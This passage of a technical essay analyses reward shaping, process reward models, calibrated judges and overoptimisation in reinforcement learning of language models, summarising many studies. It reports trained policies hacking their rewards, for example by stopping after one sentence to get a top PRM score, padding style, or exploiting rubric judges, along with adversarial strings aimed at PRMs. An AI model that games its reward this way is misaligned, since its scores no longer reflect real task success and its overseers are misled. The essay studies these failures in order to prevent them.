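| True outcome | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total reward | 3.6 | 0.5 | 4.6 | −0.5 |

Summing the scores puts the padded wrong answer ahead by 1 point, and more padding would increase its lead. If we use differences instead, the right answer wins by exactly 1, as it would with no step scores. The potential at the end is 0, so the last difference is −0.9 in both solutions, whatever score the PRM gives the final step. If the PRM had scored every restatement 0.99, the differences would still add up to −0.5.

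The cancellation that leaves the best policy unchanged also gives all wrong answers to a question the same total reward, even if one of them was nearly right. If GRPO gives each output a single reward, a group of four wrong answers still has four advantages of zero. A proxy that ranks wrong answers would restart learning there, but only by adding a reward that does not cancel.

The bonuses can change the credit for individual steps. Without discounting, the reward still to come after reaching state s is the true outcome minus Φ(s). If each step is credited with all the reward that follows it, the potential therefore acts as a baseline, which affects the gradient's noise but not its expected value. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the highest expected reward obtainable from each state, because the best remaining value, including the bonuses, is then zero in every state.

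Some methods credit each step only with the change it makes in the PRM's score. This locates mistakes immediately but loses the guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Suppose a confident phrase raises the score from 0.6 to 0.9 without affecting the chance of success. The phrase earns +0.3 every time, and the matching loss falls on a later step, so the policy learns to write the phrase. The credit is right on average only if the score equals the policy's actual probability of success from each state, so these methods need a calibrated PRM.

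### Conditions

The cancellation fails if different endings have different potentials. Suppose a developer keeps the PRM's final scores in the coat example instead of setting them to zero. Each total becomes the true outcome plus the final score minus 0.5, which is 1.4 for the right solution and −0.3 for the padded one. The right solution still ranks higher, but a fluent wrong solution with a final score of 0.95 would now get 0.45. Padding still adds no reward, but a high final score does. Outputs that hit a length limit also count as endings, and if they keep their potential, the policy is rewarded for stopping at a highly rated point.

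Decreases in score must count in full, though many developers are tempted to reward progress and ignore setbacks, as Randløv and Alstrøm did. The bonus must also use the same γ as the training objective, and each state must have the same score when a step enters it as when the next step leaves it. Updating the PRM between rounds doesn't invalidate the argument within a round, but changing it during an episode leaves potentials that don't cancel.

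### Finite training and normalisation

The theorem guarantees that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but a training run may stop long before it finds that policy. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that for several algorithms that estimate the value of each action, shaping produces the same updates as adding the potential to the initial estimates. A good potential therefore gives the agent a head start. If the potential instead assigns 0.9 to a dead end and 0.1 to the right path, the agent must first unlearn those values, and a short run may end before it does.

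Normalising the bonuses separately at each step breaks the guarantee even with unlimited training. MT-GRPO, a version of GRPO for multi-turn conversations, normalises each turn's rewards within the group, then credits a turn with its own normalised reward, those of all later turns, and the normalised outcome. For example, suppose two three-step solutions both start from a potential of 0.5. The wrong one moves to 0.6 and then 0.9, while the right one stays at 0.5 and then moves to 0.7.

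| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solution, difference | +0.1 | +0.3 | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| Right solution, difference | 0 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Wrong solution, normalised | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Right solution, normalised | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

The spread at step 3 is twice that at the other two steps, so the differences no longer cancel after division. The normalised outcome is +1 for the right solution and −1 for the wrong one. Adding it to the sums gives the first step of both solutions zero credit, so the bonuses remove the true outcome's effect on that step. Summing the bonuses before normalising the totals would have avoided this problem, because both totals contain the same −0.5.

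Singh and colleagues tested step credit based on differences by cutting each solution into six segments, sampling four continuations from each cut, and crediting each segment with the change in the estimated success rate. In one study, they centred and normalised these credits within each solution and added them to the GRPO advantage. Weights of up to 1 gave results within 3 points of training on outcomes alone, but a weight of 5 gave a result 12.4 points worse. At that weight, accuracy fell from 25% to 12% during training, even though the part of the update that only step credit can supply still pointed in almost exactly the same direction as an independent estimate of the accuracy gradient. They suggest over-optimisation, because the policy also moved about 30 times as far from its start, in KL divergence, as with the low weights.

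In a second study, without the centring, step credit led training on outcomes alone by 1.5 points after equal numbers of updates. But the continuations made up 91% of generated tokens. Training on outcomes alone ended 14.3 points ahead with equal tokens and 7.8 points ahead with equal training time. Good step credit can therefore be a poor use of computation, at least with models of this size (1.5 billion parameters in the main comparisons).

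### Iterative Reward Calibration

Many developers set step rewards by hand, without potentials. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues, 2026) shows how such rewards can go wrong and proposes a way to calibrate them. Its agents handle a simulated airline customer's requests by talking to the customer and calling tools, for example to look up or cancel a reservation. An attempt succeeds if the airline's database ends in the right state.

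Modecrua and colleagues' first dense reward gave 1.0 for a tool call that exactly matched a reference solution, 0.5 to 0.99 for a partial match, 0.3 for a call that only reads data, and 0.1 for other calls that change data. It subtracted 0.1 for errors and 0.2 for duplicate calls. When they analysed 5,952 attempts, the figure for read-only calls was 50.1% in successful attempts and 50.0% in failed ones. The 0.3 bonus therefore rewarded something that did not distinguish success from failure. The reward values still look reasonable, because an agent has to look up a reservation before it can cancel it.

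Iterative Reward Calibration sets the rewards from such data.

1. Collect attempts from the policy and record which succeeded.
2. Compare each tool call with the reference solution and assign the turn to a category, such as exact match, read-only or error.
3. For each category, compute the correlation between its presence in an attempt and success. If the correlation is large enough, set the reward to a constant times the correlation. Otherwise, set it to zero.
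4. Put the rewards through the same normalisation as in training, and check that each category's average advantage has the intended sign.
5. Repeat until every sign is right and the rewards correlate well enough with success. Two or three rounds were enough in practice.

Step 4 matters because normalisation can reverse a reward's effect. Read-only calls had an advantage of 0.05 from their own reward, but −0.65 after the outcome advantage was added, so training discouraged the calls that the bonus was meant to encourage. To prevent this, Modecrua and colleagues discount the rewards that follow each turn, normalise their sum, and give the separate outcome advantage a weight of only 0.3.

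The calibrated reward gave read-only calls 0 and other data-changing calls −0.1. The table shows the results for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on 50 test tasks that did not overlap with the training tasks.

| Training | Updates | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 58.0% |
| Sparse reward, GRPO | 480 | 54.0% |
| Sparse reward, MT-GRPO | 60 | 68.0% |
| Dense reward, MT-GRPO | 187 | 54.0% |
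| Dense reward, new advantage formula | 251 | 56.5% |
| Calibrated dense reward | not stated | 69.5% |

### How much of the gap came from the reward

According to the paper's abstract, the 14-point gap between 68% and 54% came from a mismatch between what the rewards measured and the direction of the advantages. In the paper's analysis, that mismatch accounts for only 5% of the gap, or 0.7 points, while 70% comes from the learning rate, which was three times as high in the sparse run, and 25% from the dense reward spreading the gradient over uninformative turns. No run changed just one of these factors, so the percentages are rough estimates.

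Training length is another possible cause. If the sparse runs rewarded only the outcome, as the description of the smaller model's run suggests, MT-GRPO's formula reduces to ordinary GRPO's. Yet the two sparse runs also ended 14 points apart, one after 60 updates and the other after 480. With the smaller model, accuracy under the sparse reward fell sharply after about 70 updates. The dense run lasted 187 updates.

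The test is also small. With 200 simulations (four attempts at each of 50 tasks), a success rate of 68% has a standard error of 3.3 points, or more if attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. The dense reward's 14-point deficit is probably too large to be due to chance. The calibrated reward's lead of 1.5 points over the sparse one is only three simulations out of 200, so these results give no reason to prefer it.

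A 4-billion-parameter model allows a fairer comparison. Modecrua and colleagues trained it with the sparse reward and with the calibrated one, using the same learning rate, KL penalty and number of updates. It scored 64.6% with the sparse reward and 62.0% with the calibrated one, compared with 63.8% before training. The 66.7% in their abstract comes from a calibrated run with other settings, whose results ranged from 59.1% to 66.7%. They compared all these versions on the same 50 tasks, so the 66.7% is also partly a result of picking the highest score.

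The procedure has its own weaknesses. An action can be useful even if its correlation with success is zero. If every attempt has to look up the reservation, lookups won't correlate with success, although no attempt could succeed without them. Correlation across tasks can also mislead, because an action that only hard tasks require will appear mostly in failed attempts, even when it is the right one. Comparing attempts at the same task would avoid this. The final rewards also don't follow the formula closely. Errors and unmatched data-changing calls both carry a penalty of 0.1, although the gap between successful and failed attempts was 76 points for errors and 1.6 for the unmatched calls.

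Even so, measuring whether a bonus predicts success requires only the attempts that training already produces, and it can reveal a useless bonus before anyone spends weeks training on it. Checking the sign of the advantages after normalisation takes just as little extra work.

### Partial credit and abstention

Partial credit for a finished attempt cannot be potential-based, because every ending must have the same potential. It changes the goal, and the damage may not appear on the training task. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to disprove false mathematical statements, each made by removing one hypothesis from a true theorem. The model had to produce an example that meets the remaining hypotheses but violates the conclusion, and a program checked each condition. The model could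 abstain by answering "NONE".

They compared two rewards, starting from the same model.

| | Dense reward | Sparse reward |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting the hypotheses | 0.25 × share met | 0 |
| Violating the conclusion | 0.65 | 1 |
| Correct format | 0.10 | 0 |
| Abstaining | −0.30 | 0 |
| Unreadable answer | −1 | −1 |

On 201 new false statements, the models trained with the sparse and dense rewards both found a valid counterexample about half the time. The sparse-reward model abstained on 10% of the statements and the dense-reward model on 2%. Abstaining was always wrong in this test because every statement was false.

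The difference mattered on 347 true theorems, for which no counterexample exists. In the prompt format used for training, the sparse version recognised 66% of them as true and the dense version 33%, averaged over four training runs each. The gap appeared in every run.

The dense reward makes any readable attempt better than abstaining, however small its chance of success. A failed example that meets all the hypotheses earns 0.35, while "NONE" earns −0.20. Under the sparse reward, a readable wrong example and an abstention both earn 0, so the model loses nothing by abstaining when it has no good answer. Zouak and colleagues attribute the effect to partial credit, but their dense reward also penalises abstention directly. That penalty accounts for 0.30 of the 0.55 difference, and partial credit for the other 0.25. Without partial credit, a failed attempt would still earn 0.10 and beat abstention.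 Separating the effects of partial credit and the penalty would require a run with partial credit but no penalty.

The result also depends on the prompt. When the researchers asked whether a theorem was true or false, the sparse version led by only 4 points on average and trailed in one of the four runs. So the dense reward seems to have taught the model to attempt a counterexample whenever the prompt invites one, more than it damaged its ability to judge theorems. The same habit would be dangerous in the hospital. If a reward gives credit for each field of a summary that contains a plausible entry, it encourages the model to fill in a drug dose that the record does not mention.

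### When failed attempts collect half the reward

A reward based on the number of passed checks can also reward failed attempts too much. *Terminal-RSI* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to complete command-line tasks. Each task has a program that runs many checks on the result and a strict final test of success. The first reward was P/D, where P is the number of checks passed and D is the 90th percentile of the number of checks in the task's family of similar tasks. It included no extra reward for success.

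Of 4,352 attempts, 3,104 failed, and these received 50.09% of all the reward, partly because failure was so common. The average success still earned more than the average failure, 1.01 compared with 0.41. The more serious problem was that 158 failures scored at least 1, about as much as a typical success. In 48 failures, the agent passed every check that ran but failed the final test.

Yang and colleagues changed the reward to

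S + P / (P + D′),

where S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and D′ is an adjusted constant. The second term is always less than 1, so every success now scores at least 1 and every failure less than 1. To set D′, they doubled the constant for families in which failures scored highly and divided it by four for families with long, poorly rewarded attempts. When they rescored the same attempts, the failures' share fell to 28.72%, and the averages became 1.50 for successes and 0.24 for failures. The sample counts suggest that about half of these attempts also helped to set the constants, but the new formula alone guarantees that no failure reaches 1.

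Ranking every success above every failure does not always preserve the best policy, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose one approach always fails but passes enough checks to earn 0.5. Another succeeds 30% of the time, earning 1 for the success and 0.5 for checks, and otherwise earns nothing. The second approach averages 0.45, so training would favour the one that never succeeds. Raising the success reward from 1 to 2 would lift the second approach's average to 0.75 and reverse the preference. A larger success reward makes such cases rarer, but no finite value rules them out.

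Rescoring old attempts cannot show how an agent would behave if trained on the new reward. Yang and colleagues also trained one agent with each version of the reward. At the chosen checkpoint, the agent trained on the new reward scored higher on three of four benchmarks and 0.19 points lower on the fourth. After two more updates, it had lost 2 to 3 points on three of the benchmarks. They say a matched comparison is still necessary.

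### Checking progress scores against final success

A hand-designed progress score can have a calibration curve like any other proxy. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, checked theirs in this way. They trained small agents on simulated websites, where a task might be to buy a wireless mouse for under $30. The progress score Ψ is the weighted share of conditions met, such as having the right product in the cart, and the program reads these from the site's database. The reward for each step is

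success + 0.5 × (Ψ after the step − Ψ before it) − penalties.

The penalties are 0.01 per step and 0.2 for each change that the database rejects. Repeating an action earns nothing, because the agent has to lose progress before it can regain it. But the reward is not quite potential-based. A failed attempt keeps its final progress, worth up to 0.5, so the argument about the approach that never succeeds applies here too. The formula also omits the training discount factor of 0.99, which creates a small reward for staying in a state with high progress. This reward is at most 0.005 per step, so the penalty of 0.01 outweighs it.

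To test the score, Zhang and colleagues collected attempts by partly trained agents on held-out tasks and compared each attempt's final progress score with whether it succeeded. They did the same for a score based on visible activity, such as clicks and form edits, and for a language model that judged progress from the pages. They measured AUC, calibration error, and the share of attempts with progress above 0.8 that failed. The database score did best. The activity score was high for many attempts that had achieved nothing, and the language model overrated attempts in which the page looked right but the database was wrong.

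Zhang and colleagues report that a progress score of 0.7 corresponded to a success rate of about 70%. This is hard to reconcile with their definition, which makes every condition necessary for success, so an attempt that ends with 30% of the conditions' weight unmet should always fail. One possible explanation is that some conditions hold only midway through a task. For example, an item is no longer in the cart after the order is placed. In that case, completing the task would lower the progress score and reduce the agent's reward.

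Agents trained with the progress reward succeeded on 58.7% of held-out tasks, compared with 42.6% for agents rewarded only for success, averaged over three runs each. They also scored 4 to 7 points higher on three outside benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues did not train agents on the activity score or the judge's score, so how much of the gain depended on good calibration is unknown.

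## What happens when a policy is trained against a calibrated proxy

A proxy can pass a held-out test and still fail when a policy optimises it. The test weights each kind of output by how often the starting model writes it, whereas optimisation favours whatever scores highest. Suppose 1% of the hospital's summaries include an invented but reassuring follow-up plan. Clinicians reject all of these summaries, but the judge gives them its top score of 1. A random calibration set of 100 summaries has a 37% chance of containing none of them. If the policy writes 100 summaries of a record and the hospital keeps the highest-scoring one, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 100 has an invented plan and that the hospital keeps it.

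Selecting summaries by a judge's score can lower their approval rate even if only the judge's top scores are miscalibrated. Suppose half the summaries score 0.8 and clinicians approve 80% of those, while 49% score 0.4 and clinicians approve 40% of those. The remaining 1% score 1.0, but clinicians approve none of them. The expected calibration error is then 0.01, which a few hundred labels could not distinguish from zero. Picking the highest-scoring of 4 summaries raises the approval rate from 60% to 75%, but picking the highest-scoring of 100 lowers it to 29%, because a set of 100 is much more likely to include a summary from the 1%.

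If the calibration set includes an invented plan, isotonic regression merges the top score with the 0.8 band, which removes most of the danger. Temperature and Platt scaling keep the order of the scores, so best-of-100 still selects the same summaries.

Training against the same judge follows a similar course. With a KL penalty of weight β, the policy that maximises the penalised reward gives each output a probability proportional to

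(probability under the starting model) × e^(score/β).

The table applies this formula to the hospital's example.

| β | KL divergence | Invented plans | Average score | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 1% | 0.61 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 2% | 0.68 | 66% |
| 0.2 | 0.34 | 5% | 0.76 | 72% |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 13% | 0.82 | 69% |
| 0.05 | 2.0 | 52% | 0.90 | 38% |
| 0.02 | 4.6 | nearly 100% | 1.00 | under 1% |

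The average score rises with each row of the table, while the approval rate peaks and then collapses. Summaries scored 0.8 have an 80% approval rate in every row. The rows differ only in how often the policy writes the summaries whose score is wrong.

Real training can also change how a proxy score relates to the true outcome, because the policy can learn to produce kinds of output that the starting model almost never wrote.

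### Scaling laws for overoptimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first paper to measure this rise and fall carefully. Human labels would have cost too much for the number of measurements needed, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs instead. The researchers used most of these pairs to train proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then used either best-of-n or PPO to optimise a GPT-3 policy against each proxy, and tracked the gold score.

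Two formulas fitted the results. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score is

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d).

Here β is a fitted constant, unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. The α term is the initial gain per unit of distance, and the β term is the damage that builds up as distance grows. Setting the derivative to zero puts the best-of-n peak at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a height of βd.

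The constants in these examples are made up. For best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 standard deviation of the gold score, when d = 2 and the KL divergence is 4. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, so this peak corresponds to about 147 samples. With 22,000 samples, d is 3 and the gain has fallen to 0.75. For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36, when d = 2.7 and the KL divergence is 7.4.

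Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data raised the gold score, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size. A larger policy gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

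The study also suggests that calibration can correct for a proxy that overstates gains. Suppose the proxy is the sum of the true reward and independent noise, both normally distributed. The fraction of a proxy gain that is real then follows the formula that Hu and Tang use for a winner's lead, and it is one half if the true reward and the noise have equal variances. A calibrator learns this fraction from labelled cases and discounts gains accordingly. But discounting never turns a gain into a loss, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the downturn needs another cause, such as a different kind of noise. The invented follow-up plans are one example.

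### Process reward models as the reward

More recent experiments use known answers in place of a gold model. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on AIME 2024 problems, using a PRM's score as the reward. One run used a small PRM from Skywork that estimates the chance of success. The average reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never rose above 3–4%. The other run used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the PRM that Park and colleagues calibrated. Its reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero, because the policy had learned to stop after one sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step.

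That sentence contains no mistake, so a PRM that looks for mistakes should not give it a low score. Calibrating the PRM to predict success would not fully solve this. If the policy's chance of solving a problem is p, a calibrated PRM scores the opening sentence p. Stopping there gives a certain reward of p, while finishing gives 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The average reward is the same, so training would not favor finished solutions. If the reward is the minimum of the step scores, as it was for this PRM, finishing gives a lower average reward than stopping. Giving zero reward to any output without an answer would fix this particular problem.

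The Skywork run failed differently. Training raised the policy's average score on new problems from 0.246 to 0.641. Tiwari and colleagues then had a language model rephrase the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics, and the average fell to 0.472. They therefore attribute 43% of the gain to style. Accuracy stayed close to zero, so the other 57% is not evidence of better reasoning either.

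A model this small solves almost no AIME problems, so accuracy had little room to fall and the policy had few correct solutions to learn from. The runs show that a PRM's score can approach its maximum without any gain in accuracy, but not how often this would happen on problems the policy can sometimes solve.

Tests on fixed outputs gave little warning of either failure. Tiwari and colleagues also searched for 100-token strings that would raise a PRM's score for wrong solutions. The strings they found raised the small Skywork PRM's score from 0.24 to 0.95. The search failed against the Qwen PRM, which then gave a perfect score to a single empty sentence.

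*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* compares two PRMs with the same design and training solutions, one trained on human step labels and the other on a language model's own probabilities. When they picked the best of eight solutions, accuracy averaged 60.0% with the supervised PRM and 60.1% with the unsupervised one. When they were used as rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the supervised PRM led to reward hacking in under 50 iterations, while the unsupervised one showed no sign of it through the end of training.

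A third policy, Qwen2.5-7B, hacked both the supervised and the unsupervised PRM. When the researchers added the true outcomes for 10% of the data, two of the three policies still hacked the supervised PRM before training ended in at least one run, and the third hacked it too quickly to evaluate.

When the policy did not hack the reward, training with PRM rewards could work better than training with the true answers. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 47.3% on three benchmarks after training with the unsupervised PRM, against 43.2% with the true answers. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) report a similar result in *ScalePRM*. They had a 32-billion-parameter model check each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on every step, without using the true answers. They then trained a PRM on these votes to explain its judgements, and used it to reward Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The policy averaged 47.4% on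 six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% when the reward came from checking answers.

Three of those six benchmarks have only 30 or 40 problems, and the lead on the three larger ones was 1.7 to 2.7 points. Policies also exploited the PRM, so Rahman and colleagues set the reward to zero unless the output contains exactly one answer and nothing after it.

### Rubric judges against a stronger panel

Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so researchers compare the training judge with stronger models. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The training judge was either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same responses but was not used in training.

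As a judge of the starting model's medical responses, GPT-4o-mini looked acceptable, agreeing with the panel on 83% of criteria and giving false credit on 10%. Mahmoud and colleagues then looked only at criteria that the judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. In medicine, all three panel members rejected 39% of these new credits early in training and 65% at the end. In science, the share rose from 63% to 75%. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% in both subjects, with no upward trend.

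Part of the increase may come from noise in the judge rather than more exploitation. A noisy judge gives some new false credits at every checkpoint, and these make up a larger share of the total once real improvement slows. But the policy trained with the weak judge did get worse on a separate test, HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. It peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

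A better judge could not make up for what the rubrics left out. After medical training with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 86% of prompts when it graded by the rubric. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original model on 78%. It rated the trained model's responses more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 10% penalised errors or unwanted content. Calibrating the judge against experts who apply the same rubric would not fix this, because the labels have to record whether the response is good, not just whether it meets the rubric.

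*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same rise and fall with newer Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini was again the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, graded the policy every 20 steps. On difficult medical questions, Sonnet's score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's rose to 72%. On science questions, Sonnet's score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600.

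Their remedy is to leave out a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. All responses to one prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening with a tidy list, then earns a reward only some of the time. Between steps 400 and 600, dropping half the criteria raised the largest model's average score from Sonnet by 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. The same setting did not improve the smallest model's score in medicine. Each setting had only one run, so the small differences could be chance.

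### A flat true reward that hid a collapse

Tracking the true outcome during training helps only if the failure would change the measure. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a proxy reward for citations, legal vocabulary and length. This proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7. They also logged a true reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. The true reward stayed near zero, while accuracy on 320 new questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%.

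The two results are compatible because the policy stopped answering most questions. Before training, it answered 90% of them, 50% correctly and 40% incorrectly, for an average true reward of 0.10. After training, it answered 10.9%, 7.2% correctly and 3.7% incorrectly, for an average of 0.03. A hospital that scored approvals as 1, rejections as −1 and blank summaries as 0 could similarly fail to notice that most summaries had become blank.

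The answers were probably missing because the policy filled the available space and the token limit cut them off. Outputs could have at most 256 tokens, the reward for length kept growing beyond that limit, and the prompt asked for the answer at the end. Sahoo and Shenk say they cannot distinguish this from a learned tendency not to answer without testing the trained model under a higher limit.

The study provides little evidence about calibrated proxies, because the researchers built its proxy by hand from surface features and never fitted it to correct answers. The starting model was right only half the time on yes-or-no questions, so the features may have had little relation to correctness for a calibrator to learn.

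### A calibrated judge over 100 steps

The best evidence that a calibration can remain valid during training comes from *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026). Its judge, a 26-billion-parameter model, takes a problem and a solution and outputs the probability that the final answer is correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted Platt scaling on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, then froze it. The "about a hundred labels" in their abstract refers to other tests. The judge was then used to train Qwen3-1.7B on 5,584 competition problems, with no access to the reference answers.

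The table shows accuracy on MATH500 after 100 steps, in runs that differed only in the reward.

| Reward | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge, same base model | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The 95% interval for the difference between the calibrated judge and the answer key runs from −1.8 to 1.5 points. The random reward rules out the possibility that any training at all would have produced the gain.

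Because every solution had a logged true result, the researchers could check the calibration on the policy's own 25,600 outputs. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.074, and the judge's average score stayed 4 to 6 points below the true success rate throughout. If the policy had been finding solutions that the judge overrated, the average score would have risen above the success rate.

Calibration's contribution is less clear. The ordinary judge received the same kind of Platt scaling on the same labels, and its on-policy ECE was 0.141, almost twice the better judge's. Yet the policy trained on its scores was only 1.3 points behind, with an interval that includes zero. Agnihotri and Kapoor did not train a policy on the better judge's raw scores, so the experiment does not show that the 1,024 labels improved the result. The better judge also ranked solutions well, with an AUC of 0.956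 on the policy's outputs, and ranking alone may explain most of its success.

The calibration did not hold on hard problems. In a second experiment, the policy trained for 50 steps on 1,758 problems that it usually failed, using a reward that combined the judge's probability with credit for correct early steps. The judge predicted an average success rate of 0.28, but the true rate was 0.17. Accuracy on MATH500 reached 74.1%, compared with 75.3% when training used the answer key, although that gap could be due to chance.

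Label shift would explain the direction of both errors. The answers used for calibration were right 36% of the time. The policy was right much more often than that on the full set of problems, where the judge's scores were too low, and much less often on the hard set, where they were too high. The ECE on the hard set was 0.11, the same as the gap between the two averages, so nearly all the error was in one direction. A new shift term fitted on a modest number of hard problems might remove much of it. The original calibration had an ECE of 0.142 on programming problems, and refitting on 100 programming labels cut this to 0.090.

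The main result comes from one run with one small policy. Agnihotri and Kapoor work for FuturixAI, which built the judge. The judge is also 15 times the size of the policy, which may make it unusually hard to exploit.

Whether a run reveals reward hacking also depends on its length. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave a judge known flaws, such as a bonus for particular words or for self-praise, and recorded when a 4-billion-parameter policy began to exploit them. The policy did so in six of eight settings, starting at steps 68, 91, 116, 301, 460 and 478. A 100-step run would have missed four of the six. The policy began exploiting the bonus for particular words at step 116 in one task and step 460 in another.

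Wang and colleagues found that hacking tended to start earlier when the flawed feature already correlated with good work in the first 60 steps, because training then reinforced both. The declines with rubric judges also began only after 200 steps or more, though steps are not equivalent across experiments. Agnihotri and Kapoor's run is therefore good evidence against the quick collapses seen with some PRMs, but weak evidence about slower collapses.

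### KL penalties

In the hospital's example, a β of 0.2 would have kept the policy near its best point. But the hospital could not have known this from the judge's scores, because the best β depends on how common and how overrated the unseen flaw is. If invented plans made up 0.01% of the starting model's summaries instead of 1%, a β of 0.1 would be safe and would give a higher approval rate than 0.2.

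A KL penalty also restrains useful changes as much as harmful ones. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty raised the proxy score the policy could reach at a given KL divergence, but not the gold score, so its effect on the gold score was the same as stopping training earlier. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

A small divergence doesn't guarantee safety either. In Sahoo and Shenk's run, accuracy on 84 held-out questions had dropped from 50% to 33% when the logged KL divergence was only 0.007. Training software often reports the average per token. If it did so here, a 150-token output would have a total divergence of about 1, which is past the peak in the hospital's example.

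### Ensembles

An ensemble scores each output with several proxies and uses their average, or a more cautious measure such as their minimum. This helps when the proxies have different flaws. Suppose the hospital adds four judges that each give summaries with invented plans 0.4. The average score for those summaries falls from 1 to 0.52, below the 0.8 band, so training no longer favours them. If three of the four new judges share the first one's flaw, the average is 0.88 and training favours the invented plans again. Using the minimum would still score those summaries at 0.4, but it would also penalise any good summary that a single judge underrates.

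Judges built on similar models often share flaws. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 false credits by cause. The most common causes were accepting a response that met only part of a criterion, treating something unstated as present, and matching the topic without checking the claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of causes was nearly the same. An ensemble of the two would therefore probably have the same weaknesses, though the study did not test whether both models erred on the same responses.

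The two PRMs in *Reward Under Attack* are a more promising pair to combine, since one favoured elaborate solutions and the other favoured empty ones. Tiwari and colleagues suggest combining such PRMs but did not try it. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles reduced reward hacking without eliminating it. They describe rubric dropout as an alternative in which each random subset of criteria acts as a slightly different judge, without extra computation. Dropout cannot help with a flaw that affects every criterion, or with something that no criterion mentions.

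### Early stopping on true labels

The most direct safeguard is to label some of the current policy's outputs at regular intervals and keep the checkpoint with the best true outcome. The proxy score cannot be used to choose that checkpoint. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak judge, the proxy score was still at or near its highest at the end, long after the panel's score had peaked.

Stopping training at the right time can improve results more than using a better reward. In Yang and colleagues' science runs with the largest model, training without dropout peaked at 67.5%, while the best dropout run averaged 57.4% between steps 400 and 600. The peaks with and without dropout were within about 2 points of each other in both subjects, so dropout would have added little for anyone able to stop at the peak.

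Choosing the right checkpoint takes many labels. If clinicians approve about 70% of summaries and the hospital labels 100 at each checkpoint, the difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of 6.5 points, which is small enough to notice a fall of 20 points. Detecting a fall of 5 points four times out of five would take about 1,300 labels per checkpoint, or somewhat fewer if the same records are summarised each time. Luck also inflates the winning checkpoint's score, as it does when choosing among judges, so the hospital would need fresh labels to estimate that checkpoint's approval rate.

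Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no labels. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, have it write ten responses, and compute how much less likely the same policy would be to write them without the rubric. This gap shrinks as training succeeds, because the policy does by default what the rubric asks. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak. But the gap only measures how closely the policy follows the rubric, so it would not have shown that the panel preferred the original model once the rubric was set aside.

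Early stopping can only choose among the policies that training produces. On HealthBench, the policy trained against the weak judge peaked at 0.293, while the one trained against the strong judge reached 0.316 and was still rising. Exceeding the weak judge's peak requires a better proxy, and improving a proxy requires labeling the outputs that training leads to or retraining the reward model as the policy changes.

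## Which outputs to label and when to label again

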